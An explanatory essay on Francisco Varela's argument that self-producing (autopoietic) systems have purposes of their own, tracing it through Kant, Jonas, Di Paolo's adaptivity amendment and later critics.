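# Francisco Varela on intrinsic teleology: do only self-producing systems have purposes of their own?

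## The dispute over purpose in living things, and Varela's starting point

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the purpose it serves. This is straightforward for a thermostat, which holds a room at 20 degrees because a manufacturer built it to hold a temperature and somebody set it to 20. A bacterium also holds certain quantities steady, such as the concentration of salts inside it, and dies if they drift too far. But nobody built the bacterium or chose the levels it maintains, so if it has an "aim" of staying alive, that aim must come from something other than a designer or user.

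A thermostat has an external purpose, which it has because someone made it or uses it for something. A bacterium's purpose, if it has one, would be a case of intrinsic teleology, meaning purpose that arises from a system's own organization without a maker, user or observer to assign it. Whether anything in nature has such purposes is an old dispute, which the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) approached through the study of cells.

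Varela studied in Chile and then at Harvard, where he earned a doctorate in 1970 with a thesis on insect retinas, according to Observer Web's *Francisco J. Varela*. In *The Emergent Self*, on the website Edge, he said he was best known for revising ideas about the immune system, for the "enactive" view of the mind, which roots cognition in bodily action, and for autopoiesis, or self-production. He and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana introduced the word "autopoiesis" in 1971 for the organization of a minimal living system.

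Varela's argument about purpose appears mainly in two texts. He gave the first, "Autopoiesis and a Biology of Intentionality", as the opening talk of a workshop at Dublin City University on 25 and 26 August 1992, and it was published in McMullin's proceedings, *Autopoiesis and Perception*. Whitaker's bibliography *Autopoiesis and Enaction* (2001) lists a printed version from the workshop and an online version with a 1994 copyright, so the talk appears under both years. Varela reused parts of a 1991 article in it. Xabier Barandiaran, who translated the talk into Spanish as *Autopoiesis y una Biología de la Intencionalidad* (2003), points out that Varela refers back to a computer example he never described, and attributes this to the reuse.

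The second text is *Life after Kant* (2002), which Andreas Weber of the Humboldt University in Berlin wrote with Varela. It came out in the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* after Varela's death. In it, they affirm that self-production implies teleology, which Varela denies in the talk.

### Kant's natural purposes

The 2002 paper starts from Immanuel Kant, as its title suggests. His *Critique of Judgement* (1790) contains both the idea that Weber and Varela want to keep and the restriction they want to lift.

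Kant first sets aside relative or external purposiveness, the usefulness of one thing to another, which he thinks explains very little. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe, it left tracts of sand where pines grow well, which raises the question of whether nature put the sand there for the pines. Similarly, grass feeds the ox and the ox feeds people, so one could ask whether grass exists for people. Kant answers that such usefulness would amount to a purpose of nature only if the thing that benefits were itself a purpose of nature, and observation cannot settle that. Even when the chain reaches people, "we do not see why it is necessary that men should exist".

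Inner purposiveness concerns how a thing is organized in itself, whatever use others make of it. Kant provisionally says that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which produces itself in three ways. It produces other trees, which continue its species. It grows by turning what it absorbs into its own kind of material. Its parts also sustain each other, since the tree produces its leaves but dies if they are repeatedly stripped off.

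He then makes the formula more precise by setting two conditions. First, the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, since each wheel is there because of its place in the watch. Second, the parts must produce one another. A watch does not meet this condition, because one wheel moves another but does not make it. It also does not replace lost parts, repair itself, or turn foreign material into other watches. Only something that meets both conditions counts as a natural purpose, and organisms are the only such things we know of.

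The reason to call this a *purpose*, and not merely a causal loop, is that the whole organism seems to govern its parts much as a plan would, though there is no planner. Kant's model for purposive causation is a landlord's house. The house brings in rent, but the thought of the rent also caused the house to be built, so the effect, as an idea, comes before its own cause. Moss and Newman (2015), in *The Grassblade Beyond Newton*, describe the resulting dilemma. Under the physics of Kant's day, the organization of a living thing could only be a stupendous accident, but taking purpose literally meant putting a mind into matter at every level or a designer above it.

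Kant's solution is to treat the concept of a natural purpose as "regulative", a rule for how we investigate organisms, and not "constitutive", a statement about what they are. He claims that we, given the sort of mind we have, cannot conceive of certain natural things being produced except by a cause acting by design. He refuses to assert that they could not be produced in any other way. Human understanding assembles wholes out of parts, so when a whole seems to come before its parts, we can picture it only as an idea in somebody's mind. An understanding that grasped wholes directly might find a mechanism in these things instead of a purpose.

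Kant's restriction has two parts, and readers often remember only one. He says it is absurd to hope for "another Newton" who will explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design. In the same passage, he says it would be presumptuous to claim that nature contains no mechanism that could produce one without design. In his view, biologists should explain as much as they can mechanically, but they will always need explanations by purpose too.

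Kant scholars still debate whether this is coherent, because a purpose seems to be a product of design and a natural object is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* reports several answers. Hannah Ginsborg takes "purpose" to mean that there is a way an organism ought to be, even though no one designed it to be that way. Andrea Gambarotto thinks the notion is incoherent because Kant never separated teleology from intention. Weber and Varela also call Kant's position unstable, but they take this as a reason to complete his account.

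### From natural purpose to teleonomy

Darwin supplied an explanation that Kant had not foreseen. Variants arise by chance, the ones that help their bearers survive and breed become more common, and after enough generations the result looks like design. On this account, the organization of living things is still an accident with respect to the laws of physics, but it builds up through many small accidents filtered by selection. According to Moss and Newman, natural selection replaced Kant's teleology as the thing biologists could assume while they worked on something else. They think this was a bad exchange, because biologists could credit any feature to selection and never ask how the physics and chemistry of a growing embryo produce it. Moss and Newman tell this history as critics arguing for a rival research programme, but their point about what selection leaves unexplained does not depend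 on that programme.

Ideas of purpose persisted in biology after Darwin. Ernst Mayr recounts in *The Idea of Teleology* that many of Darwin's opponents accepted that species evolve but found natural selection so unpalatable that they turned to any other mechanism they could find. One was orthogenesis, the idea that lineages develop toward a set end. Biologists of every persuasion also continued to say that hearts are *for* pumping blood.

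In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems. His reason, quoted in Hennig (2011), was that describing something as end-directed then "does not carry a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". Others adopted the word and defined it in different ways. According to Okasha, in *Goal attributions in biology*, its original point was to distinguish an objective and scientifically important notion of goal-directedness from discredited ideas such as evolution following a plan.

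Weber and Varela use "teleonomy" in a more deflationary sense, to mean that organisms only look purposive and that talk of purposes is a convenience that a causal description can always replace. This is a little unfair to Pittendrigh, if Okasha is right about his original aim. But many biologists and philosophers have held the deflationary view, and Weber and Varela cite Richard Dawkins and Ernest Nagel for it. They also insist, correctly, that it is not Kant's view, because Kant thought human beings could never give up talk of purposes.

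Weber and Varela mainly object that the debate after Darwin confused two questions. Natural selection deals with apparent design, such as why bacteria have equipment that suits their surroundings so well. Kant asked about the inner organization of an individual organism. Someone could know exactly how selection produced bacteria that keep their salts in balance and still wonder whether a particular bacterium has any purpose of its own in doing so. A teleonomist will reply that no further question remains. To show otherwise, Weber and Varela need an account of what makes an organism an individual, which autopoiesis is supposed to provide.

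### The definition of autopoiesis

Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself*, an introduction to the 1974 paper on autopoiesis, explains that people usually define a living thing either by its ingredients (molecules and their reactions) or by typical traits (metabolism, growth, response to stimuli, self-replication and evolution). Varela (1997) rejected both approaches. In a passage he used in both the Dublin talk and a later article, he wrote that "living" must refer to the process that constitutes the organism, "not the materialities that go into it, or an enumeration of properties". He wanted a description general enough to cover life in other solar systems and life that people might one day make, but concrete enough that a biologist could see the process at work in an actual cell.

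On his definition, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that build up and break down components, where those components

1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain where they exist.

In the bacterium, for example, nutrients cross the membrane, and enzymes break them down and use the pieces and the energy to build new molecules. Some of these are enzymes that replace worn-out ones, so the network keeps renewing itself (clause 1). Others are fatty molecules that join the membrane and keep the cell distinct from the water around it (clause 2). The membrane in turn keeps the enzymes and half-finished products close enough together to react. If it is torn open, the contents drift apart, the reactions stop, and the cell stops making new membrane. If the enzymes are poisoned, the membrane decays because its molecules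 are no longer replaced.

Matter constantly passes through the cell, but the pattern of production stays the same. Varela adds that the cell keeps its identity only while its linked processes withstand disturbances. Past some threshold, which differs from system to system, it falls apart. The system's viability is the range of states within that threshold.

Weber and Varela say that Kant anticipated the definition of autopoiesis "almost literally", which is fair for the mutual production of parts. But Kant's example of a tree does not clearly fit the definition. Weber and Varela apply it to the single cell and say that a multicellular organism is not itself a higher-order autopoietic unit. They say such an organism inherits its autonomy through its "neural identity", but a tree has no neurons. They leave the details to other works, so the status of plants remains unclear.

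Many things organize themselves without producing themselves. A thin layer of oil heated from below forms regular, rolling convection cells once the temperature difference is large enough. These cells resemble an organism in that nobody arranges them and they last only while heat flows through. But the pattern does not make the oil, and the pan holds the oil in place, so convection fails clause 1. A set of chemicals in which each reaction's product speeds up another reaction comes closer, because it makes its own components. In an open beaker, though, it makes no boundary between itself and the rest of the liquid.

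Weber and Varela complain that writers often confuse autopoiesis with both of these. Their own account of the difference goes well beyond the two clauses, since they say that an individual appears with autopoiesis, along with the origin of "concern". Not everyone agrees that purposiveness, if there is any, must start where autopoiesis does. Mossio and Bich (2014), who tie teleology to a related kind of closed organization, say it is controversial whether patterns like those in convection already show some simpler form of self-determination.

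The definition also specifies no materials, not even carbon or DNA. In the Dublin talk Varela mentions work from 1989 with Pier Luigi Luisi on reverse micelles, tiny droplets of water with a skin of soap-like molecules. A reaction inside the droplet makes more of the molecules that form the skin. Varela thought this came very close to a minimal autopoietic system, although it has no genes.

Varela's definition also leaves out reproduction. He regards it as a complication added to something more basic, since a unit must exist before it can copy itself. He says this priority is logical, not historical, and grants that life could not have lasted on a turbulent young planet without reproduction. Still, an individual organism, such as a mule, can be alive but sterile. The omission also matters to the dispute with teleonomy, because natural selection requires reproduction. A definition without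 reproduction therefore does not rest on selection, and if autopoietic systems have purposes, those purposes do not come from a history of selection.

The definition deliberately leaves out purpose. Maturana and Varela had set function and purpose aside from the outset in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). Varela requires only that the components produce one another and the boundary, not that they exist for the sake of one another and of the whole, as Kant's parts do. A chemist could check whether a droplet meets both clauses without asking what anything in it is for. Anyone who wants to derive purposes from self-production has to add further steps.

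## From self-production to a point of view: the 1992 essay

The two clauses of Varela's definition mention only components, a network and a boundary. In the Dublin talk he tries to argue from these to intentionality, the directedness of a mental state or act toward something. He told the workshop, in the text that McMullin published, that autopoiesis provides "a natural entry" into the subject. He argues that a self-producing network makes a unit, which gives its surroundings a significance they did not have before. On his account, disturbances then become something the unit has to compensate for, and doing so is already a simple form of cognition. He repeated much of this, often word for word, in *Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997), an article for researchers on artificial life.

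### Environment and world

A cell that keeps rebuilding itself also determines what counts as outside it. A chemist can describe a drop of pond water without mentioning any organism, by listing its temperature, its salts and the sugar concentration at each point. Varela calls the surroundings described this way the "environment". Once a bacterium is in the drop, some of what is there helps it continue and some damages it. Varela calls the surroundings, as they matter to the organism, its "world". The world has a "surplus of significance" over the environment, and he calls this surplus the mother of intentionality.

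His main example is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. Such cells tumble until they happen to face a direction in which their exposure to sugar rises, then swim forward (Thompson and Stapleton 2008, *Making Sense of Sense-Making*). According to Varela, biologists describe this in two ways and switch between them without noticing. One description covers the sugar's effect on the membrane, the thickness of the water and the mechanics of the flagellum, the whip-like filament that drives the cell. The other is that the bacterium is feeding. Biologists pick these physical facts out of countless others because of their part in feeding.

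Without the bacterium, the sugar gradient remains but is no longer a gradient of food. Varela writes that "There is no food significance in sucrose" unless a bacterium heads for it and breaks it down to keep itself going. In the same drop, sucrose would not be food for a bacterium that lacked the enzymes to break it down. The physics still matters, because sucrose could not feed anything if it did not spread through water and cross membranes. Varela claims that the organism's world rests on such regularities and adds something to them.

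A sceptic could answer that "food for" is an ordinary relation, like "soluble in". Salt dissolves in water and not in oil, but nobody concludes that water has a perspective on salt. Varela's best reply is that water remains water whether or not salt dissolves in it, while a cell exists only as long as its network keeps running, so sugar affects whether the cell exists. The two cases do differ, but whether that difference amounts to a *perspective* depends on how the cell responds.

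### Acting on what is missing

A cell would starve if it sealed itself off from its environment, so it stays open and the environment constantly disturbs it. A chemical inside it runs low, or its membrane tears. Varela calls these events breakdowns. He treats each one as "the initiation of an action on what is missing", and that action restores the network. He immediately adds that this implies no teleology.

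Varela illustrates this with the computer model that he, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974. Its description is missing from the Dublin talk, but he summarizes it in the later article. Particles of a raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a two-dimensional grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, the links join into chains, and after a while the links decay. Raw material passes through a chain easily, links hardly ever do, and catalysts never do. Under these rules, a chain sometimes closes into a loop. When part of the loop decays, loose links can bond into the gap and close it again.

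Living cells do much more than this. They admit one kind of ion and keep out another, and they swim up a gradient rather than down it. Nothing in the water marks one ion or direction as the right one, so the cell has to supply the relevance itself. Varela describes this as a permanent lack in living things, and says that an observer who sees a cell continually acting on what it lacks is seeing cognition. Cognition in his sense includes both the physical link to the environment that lets the cell continue and the significance that this link takes on for the cell as a whole.

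Varela expected his audience to balk at the word "cognitive" for a single cell. He defended it by pointing out that the same pattern recurs in brains, where nobody objects to the word. He thought "information" would be worse because it suggests that meanings already exist in the environment for organisms to collect. He wrote, "In physical terms there is stuff, but it is for nobody", punning on "no body". Once there is a body, he thought, the stuff takes on form for a self. Thompson and Stapleton accept most of Varela's picture but leave open whether bacteria are cognitive or only "proto-cognitive". The label matters less than the substantive claim that a bacterium treats some things as better for it than others, and that it does so *because* it produces itself.

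### The same pattern in the nervous system

Varela next takes the identity of a many-celled animal for granted and asks what its nervous system contributes. He observes that animals that move have neurons linking their sense organs to their muscles. This link is circular because moving changes what the animal senses, which in turn changes how it moves. He therefore thinks that laboratory stimuli, which experimenters deliver independently of what the animal is doing, are a poor guide to ordinary perception.

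Most of the circle lies inside the brain. Varela estimates that humans have roughly 10 million sensory neurons, 1 million motor neurons and 100 billion interneurons, the cells in between, so what a neuron does depends largely on other neurons. He calls this operational closure, meaning that the processes of a network depend on one another in a loop. He takes the word "closure" from mathematics, where a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. He says it would be nonsense to read the term as isolation from the environment.

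Varela defines the closed nervous system with two clauses that resemble those for the cell. Its subnetworks continuously maintain stable patterns linking sensation and movement, and they make the whole animal a unit that behaves and moves through space. A cell is a unit because it has a membrane, whereas this second kind of unit exists as coordinated behavior. This coordination needs no central controller. He cites a 1986 experiment in which 5 to 100 million neurons across a cat's brain were active while the cat pressed a lever in a simple visual task. In humans, he says, such groups of neurons take about 200 to 500 milliseconds to settle into a coherent pattern.

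Varela uses color to show again how an animal's world differs from its environment. Fish, birds, mammals and insects have evolved different color spaces, which differ even in their number of dimensions, so they do not simply see the same colors with more or less precision. Light and reflecting surfaces limit what an animal can see, but Varela argues that the colors it sees also depend on its nervous system and its evolutionary history. The animal must also value whatever it encounters in some way (like, dislike or ignore it) and act accordingly.

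The parallel with the cell is weaker than Varela suggests. The color example shows that perception depends on the perceiver's makeup, which someone could accept while rejecting everything he says about closure. More importantly, a breakdown in a cell can end the cell, but patterns of neural activity form and dissolve several times a second without anything dying. If a predator matters to a rabbit, it is surely because it threatens the rabbit's body, and Varela took the body's identity for granted at the start.

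### Harnad's and Searle's problems

Varela claims that his account unambiguously answers two problems about symbols. Both are objections to the theory, dominant in the 1970s, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, as a computer does. Thompson (1997) sets out both in detail in *Symbol Grounding*.

The first comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A computer handles symbols by their form alone, so something else has to determine what they mean. In a computer model of a cell, a string of digits stands for sugar only because a programmer or user interprets it that way. If thoughts are symbols too, it is unclear what gives them their meaning, since there is nobody outside the mind to interpret them.

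The philosopher John Searle raised a problem one level down, about whether a physical thing can contain symbols in the first place. As Thompson reconstructs it, Searle reasons that:

1. computation consists of manipulating symbols;
2. what makes something a symbol of a given type is its form;
3. a physical system has such forms only relative to an observer, who decides which of its states count as which symbols;
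4. so nothing is a computer in itself, and the brain is not one either.

Varela replies to Harnad that meaning arises together with the organism's own point of view, beginning with the cell, so nobody has to assign it. He replies to Searle that self-constituting units develop regular elements that can combine with one another. His examples are the genetic code in cells and groups of neurons in the brain.

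Varela spends only a paragraph on this, but Thompson works out the case of the genetic code. Three letters of DNA specify one amino acid, a building block of proteins. The triplet AAG, for example, specifies lysine in organisms from bacteria to humans. The code is nearly universal but arbitrary, in that a code with two of the assignments swapped would apparently work just as well. Its elements also combine freely, and each triplet belongs definitely to one type or another. These features are characteristic of a symbol system, but nothing outside the cell has to interpret the code. The cell makes proteins by decoding its DNA, and the decoding requires proteins that the cell has made.

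This shows that biologists could not have chosen a different mapping from triplets to amino acids, but it does not clearly refute Searle. Thompson grants that when we say DNA "codes for" a protein, we are abbreviating a long and very stable sequence of chemical events. Searle could accept the chemistry and still insist that the abbreviation is ours. Thompson answers that the stability of the sequence justifies treating the triplets as symbols, and that science cannot, as Searle wants, separate what something is from how we find out what it is. The disagreement then depends on that general principle, which facts about cells do not settle. Varela's position also has a gap, because the soap-skinned droplets he regarded as nearly autopoietic have no genes, so self-production alone does not seem to bring a code with it.

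The reply to Harnad is incomplete in a different way. It offers an account of how sugar can matter to a bacterium, which has no word for sugar. Someone who accepts the account would still need to explain how a symbol in a human mind comes to stand for sugar, even when the person is not hungry and no sugar is nearby.

### Di Paolo's amendment

The most important criticism of the argument comes from Di Paolo (2005), who wants it to succeed. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, he accepts that self-production matters but denies that it is enough to give a cell a point of view. He argues that autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a network either regenerates itself and its boundary or does not. The definition therefore separates living cells from dead ones but does not rank a living cell's conditions as better or worse. Yet a bacterium that already has enough sugar to be alive still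 swims up a gradient toward more.

What is missing, in his view, is adaptivity. A system is adaptive if, in some circumstances, it can regulate its own states and its relation to the environment so that, when its states are close enough to the limits of its viability,

1. it distinguishes tendencies that carry it toward the limit from tendencies that carry it away, and acts on the difference; and
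2. as a result, it turns tendencies of the first kind into the second kind, or at least brings them closer to it, and so keeps its future states from reaching the limit while still heading outward.

An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose a cell stores nutrient and dies when the store falls to 1 unit. It now holds 5 units. Each minute it burns 2 and takes in 1 from the water, so it loses 1 unit a minute and has 4 minutes to live.

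A merely robust cell does nothing about the loss. Its store drops to 4, 3 and 2 units, and after 4 minutes it dies. It can still withstand some bad luck. If a current brought richer water after 3 minutes, the cell would survive with 2 units left. Until it dies, it satisfies the definition of autopoiesis as well as it did at the start.

An adaptive cell reacts when its store falls to 3 units, which happens after 2 minutes. It then has 2 minutes to find water that supplies at least the 2 units a minute it burns. The cell must also respond differently to a falling store and a rising one, which is why the definition refers to tendencies. If the cell held 3 units but was taking in 3 a minute, its store would be growing, and swimming off could take it away from good water.

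The example also explains the preference for more sugar. Water that supplies 2 units a minute and water that supplies 3 would both keep the cell alive, so they are equally good by the standard of autopoiesis. But a cell close to its limit stays there with 2 units a minute and moves away from it with 3. Thompson and Stapleton, who adopt Di Paolo's amendment, say that self-production provides only the norm of continuing to exist, and that adaptivity is needed for graded conditions such as health, stress and fatigue.

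The example has so far ignored the energy used in searching for food. If swimming burns an extra half unit a minute, the adaptive cell has 80 seconds instead of 2 minutes, and if it had waited until its store was down to 2 units, it would have only 40 seconds. Real bacteria face a similar problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020), *E. coli* puts more resources into its energy-intensive swimming equipment when food is scarce, even if there is no gradient to follow. The researchers hypothesize that the bacteria are allocating resources in advance. This resembles the adaptive cell's early reaction, but it does not show that a bacterium detects how close it is to dying, because a link between slow growth and more swimming equipment could produce the same behavior.

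Di Paolo's distinction between robust and adaptive systems exposes a weakness in Varela's idea of acting on what is missing. In the 1974 model, the loop closes its gap because links keep moving and bonding by the same rules as before the break. Nothing in the model detects that the loop is close to falling apart, so the loop is robust but not adaptive. A bacterium that changes course as the sugar concentration falls is doing something different in kind, yet Varela describes both in the same terms.

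Varela's examples from living cells, such as admitting one ion and not another, already involve regulation, as his defenders can fairly point out. But he says that these actions follow from the nature of autopoiesis itself, when a system could satisfy both clauses of his definition without them and simply run until its materials gave out.

Di Paolo requires both self-production and adaptivity, because a system that regulates itself without producing itself has no limits of its own. An engineer could build a tank that opens a valve whenever its contents fall toward some mark. The tank would respond differently to good and bad tendencies, but only relative to a limit the engineer chose, and it would still be a tank if it ran dry. The cell's limit is the point at which it stops existing, and its own network determines that point. Because the cell produces itself, it has something to lose, and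 adaptivity makes it sensitive to whether it is about to lose it. Together, the two conditions yield what he and others call sense-making, in which an organism treats what it encounters as good, bad or indifferent for its own continuation.

Thompson and Stapleton agree that the two conditions are jointly sufficient, but they do not think the first has to be *chemical* self-production. They require adaptive autonomy, which means that a system must maintain its own identity through operational closure and regulate itself. It must do so under precarious conditions, in which its component processes would run down if the network stopped supporting them. Bacteria meet this requirement by producing themselves. A nervous system does not build a membrane around itself, but it might meet the requirement in another way, because its activity may still depend on a closed network of this kind.

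## From a point of view to real purposes: the 2002 argument

A bacterium that treats sugar as good for its own continuation seems to have a purpose, but for most of his career Varela refused to say so. He and Maturana called living systems "purposeless" in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, and in the Dublin talk he still denied that a cell's acting on what is missing implies any teleology. Ten years later, he and Weber wrote that teleology is a real feature of organisms.

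In *Life and mind*, Thompson (2004) describes how the change came about. He and Varela had both been reading Kant and the philosopher Hans Jonas. In June 1999 Thompson emailed Varela to say that Varela's old view of teleology seemed inconsistent with his new commitment to phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of teleology and would rather talk about sense-making. Whether sense-making "turns into teleology", he said, "is another matter". Thompson thought sense-making was arguably teleological already, and he pressed the point again in December. This time Varela wrote that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", one intrinsic to "life in action".

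Thompson finds it strange that the 2002 paper never mentions Varela's reversal. He attributes the reversal to Varela's immersion in phenomenology, his study of biologists influenced by Kant and, more tentatively, his experience of terminal illness, which included a liver transplant and chemotherapy. None of these is a discovery about cells, and Weber and Varela even take their definition of autopoiesis from *Patterns of Life*, an article in which Varela had still disavowed teleology. Since the definition stayed the same, the new conclusion must come from elsewhere, and most of it comes from Jonas.

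### Jonas on metabolism and concern

Unlike a stone, which lasts because its matter stays in place, an organism lasts by replacing its matter. Jonas thought philosophers had missed how odd this is. In the passages that Weber and Varela quote, he says that an organism that coincided with the sum of its matter would have ceased to live. Its form continues only because the organism keeps working to maintain it, so Jonas calls an organism's existence its "own achievement".

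The organism does not depend on any particular batch of matter, but it must always find more. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". Sooner or later, an organism will fail to meet its needs. Jonas thought concern enters the world this way, because a thing that exists only through its own activity, and can stop existing, has a stake in what happens to it. He described mortality as "the narrow door through which value" entered an indifferent universe.

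Jonas did not think a biologist could establish this by observation alone. Sachs (2022) explains why in *Naturalized Teleology*. An observer who had no body and knew only the laws of physics could account for everything that happens in a bacterium, but would see only particles passing through a region of space, and the bacterium's individuality would look like a fiction. Jonas held that "life can only be known by life", and that we can recognize the bacterium as an individual because we are living bodies ourselves and know from the inside what it is to stay alive.

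### The argument and its double conclusion

Weber and Varela think Jonas and the theory of autopoiesis arrived independently at the same idea, and that Jonas lacked only an empirical theory of self-production. Their argument is spread over the whole paper, but it comes to this:

1. Organisms fit Kant's description of natural purposes.
2. Autopoiesis explains how a thing can organize itself in this way, which Kant thought human beings could never explain without appealing to purposes.
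3. We know from our own case that we strive to continue. Because we are alive, we can recognize the same striving in other organisms, down to bacteria that swim away from a chemical repellent.
4. So the purposiveness of organisms is real, and observers do not merely read it into them.

They find this purposiveness in two "modes". In the basic mode, an organism maintains its own identity. In the second, which follows from the first, the organism gives its surroundings a meaning because it has an identity to maintain. For example, a bacterium keeps itself alive, which is the first mode, and sugar is therefore food for it, which is the second.

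Weber and Varela close the paper with what they call a double conclusion. They argue first that we can recover a strong notion of intrinsic teleology "only by considering the embodied organism as self-producing individuality." They then argue that once we admit that organisms are individuals with a precarious existence, we cannot avoid teleology. Roughly, the first claim makes self-production necessary for intrinsic purpose and the second makes it sufficient.

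Even if all three premises are true, they support only the second half, because they concern organisms and cannot show that nothing else has purposes of its own. To justify the word "only", Weber and Varela would have had to rule out the other candidates, but they consider few besides natural selection. The sentence can also be read more modestly, as a claim about how *we* can make sense of intrinsic purpose that leaves open which things have it.

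### Whether this answers Kant

The first premise leaves out part of what Kant required. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a recent paper on Kant and theories of biological organization, uses the philosopher Philippe Huneman's names for Kant's two conditions. "Design" is the dependence of the parts on the whole, and "epigenesis" is the parts' production of one another. Autopoiesis covers only epigenesis, but Kant thought we could not understand epigenesis in organisms without design. Huneman explains why with the example of a normal chick and a deformed one that cannot survive. Both obey the laws of physics, so a biologist cannot tell from those laws alone which is normal and needs some idea of what a chick is supposed to be.

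Self-production can partly replace this idea, because the deformed chick cannot keep itself alive. But the same paper mentions butterflies that are half male and half female. If one of them flies and feeds well enough to stay alive, it succeeds as a self-producing system, even if an entomologist would call it abnormal. Weber and Varela could accept that the butterfly isn't failing to meet any purpose, but then they have kept less of Kant's notion than their first premise suggests.

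The second premise has a different problem. Kant's restriction was about how we can understand organisms, and he left open whether some mechanism produces them. If autopoiesis explains a cell entirely through its chemistry, a Kantian can say that we no longer need purposes to understand it. If we still need them, Kant's restriction still applies. Either way, explaining the mechanism does not make the purpose real.

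Weber and Varela's boldest answer is that human beings can grasp wholes directly, which Kant denied. They claim we can do this because our perspective as living matter is "nothing less than this intellectus archetypus", Kant's name for a mind with that ability. This is far too strong. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, such a mind would see how a moth's caterpillar and adult stages belong together as plainly as we see that a three-angled figure has three sides. Being alive gives us no such insight, since people know they are hungry without knowing what a liver does.

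So Weber and Varela bypass Kant's restriction without refuting it, and some philosophers still defend a version of it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* lists Angela Breitenbach, and Huneman with Hugh Desmond, among those who treat purpose as a guide to research. Ginsborg points out that this view also has a difficulty, since it is hard to see how anyone could regard a thing *as if* someone had designed it without regarding it as actually designed.

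### From human striving to a bacterium's

The argument now depends mostly on the third premise. Few people would deny that they want to go on living, at least most of the time, but it is much less clear what they can infer from this about bacteria.

Jonas argued from continuity. Living things form a vast spectrum, and he asked where inwardness could begin if not "at the very beginning of life". But a gradual change can still produce a real difference, as day differs from night even though no particular minute divides them. The argument also proves too much. Chemistry presumably shaded into life by degrees, so the same reasoning would extend inwardness to chemistry. Weber and Varela come close to accepting this consequence when they call teleology "a primordial tendency of matter" that shows itself in organisms. If they mean it literally, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that purpose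 begins with self-production.

Thompson accepts Jonas's dictum but doubts that single cells are conscious. He thinks that experiencing something requires being able to form intentions toward it, and that even minimal self-awareness probably requires a nervous system. He also wants to leave room for the unconscious processes that regulate life, which is difficult if even cells are conscious. These are sensible reasons, but they make the third premise harder to use. People know about their own striving because they feel it. If a bacterium feels nothing, then what it shares with us is a kind of organization, and the inference has to rest on that alone.

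Thompson defends the dictum as a claim about our concepts. He suggests that we could not recognize a self-producing system unless it resembled the bodily selfhood we know first-hand. That may be true, but where a concept comes from does not settle what it applies to. Jonas himself held, for example, that we know causes through the effort of pushing against things that resist us. Even if he was right, a physicist can say that gravity pulls a stone down without supposing that anything is making an effort.

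In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward accuse Jonas of a "problematic anthropomorphism" that puts the enactive approach at odds with the science its proponents hope to reform. Among the published replies, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* maintains that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose in a rigorous, scientific way. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* accuses Villalobos and Ward of anthropomorphism themselves, and *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* suggests that a modern form of anthropomorphism may be compatible with the life sciences.

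Villalobos and Ward answered, in a passage Sachs quotes, that enactivists identify self-production with purpose without explaining how purposes emerge from processes that have none. This seems right as a criticism of the 2002 paper. Weber and Varela write that an individual that produces itself is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency", but they don't explain why this follows.

### Circles and candle flames

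Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that without Jonas, the theory of autopoiesis does not support real purposes. They contrast the enactivists, who take an "existential" attitude and attribute purposes and values to all organisms, with Maturana, who studied organisms as he would any other natural phenomenon. Both sides agree that an organism's sensing and moving form a closed loop through the environment. Maturana concluded that the loop itself contains no distinction between inside and outside, and that only an observer draws one.

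Villalobos and Ward support him by comparing an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, with a circle, which has none of these. If sensing and moving form a circle, its structure gives no reason to say that the organism's activity points at the environment. They suggest that we see it as pointing there because we are standing in the environment ourselves.

The comparison works less well against Weber and Varela than against its main target, a 2007 book by Thompson that relies on loops of sensing and moving. If the loop that runs through a bacterium and the water around it breaks down, the bacterium falls apart but the water is still water. This asymmetry gives some reason to say that the loop matters for the bacterium in a way it does not for the water.

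Their other example, a candle flame, is harder to answer. The flame continues only if its surroundings supply certain gases, such as oxygen, while argon makes no difference to it. It also alters the air that sustains it, and when it goes out, the air remains. Yet nobody thinks a flame seeks oxygen or values it. Villalobos and Ward allow that a closed loop and a selective relation to the surroundings might together produce purposes even though neither does so alone, but they think enactivists still have to explain why. They also leave open whether some other argument could justify the existential attitude.

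Cummins (2020), who is sympathetic to enactive theory, raises a related doubt in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account* and finds Weber and Varela's argument "somewhat convoluted". In his view, a description of a cell's reactions includes no purposes; observers introduce them when they pick the cell out as a unit and ask what its activities are for. Varela himself had said in 1979 that talk of functions is shorthand for long causal chains. Cummins concludes that the observer supplies the norm by which a dead cell has failed, since we can also tell when a tornado exists and when it has gone.

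This goes a little too far, because observers who decide to study a cell do not decide whether it is dead. But they may well contribute the judgment that its death is a *failure*, and the 2002 paper does not show that the cell has any standard for failure apart from our judgment.

### Purpose without Jonas

Supporters of the "organizational approach", such as Mossio, Bich and Alvaro Moreno, try to find that standard in the causal structure of organisms. Their basic concept is the constraint, a structure that channels a process and stays unchanged while the process runs. An enzyme does this for a chemical reaction, and blood vessels do it for the flow of blood. Over longer periods constraints wear out, so something has to maintain them. A system has "closure of constraints" if each constraint depends on another in the system and helps to maintain another. The heart, for example, needs oxygen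 from the lungs, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps.

Energy and matter still flow through the system, and the closure holds only among the constraints. Sachs argues that this combination explains Jonas's needful freedom in scientific terms, without requiring a biologist to know what striving feels like. The organism is free because closure protects it against some changes in its surroundings, and needful because its constraints depend on energy from outside.

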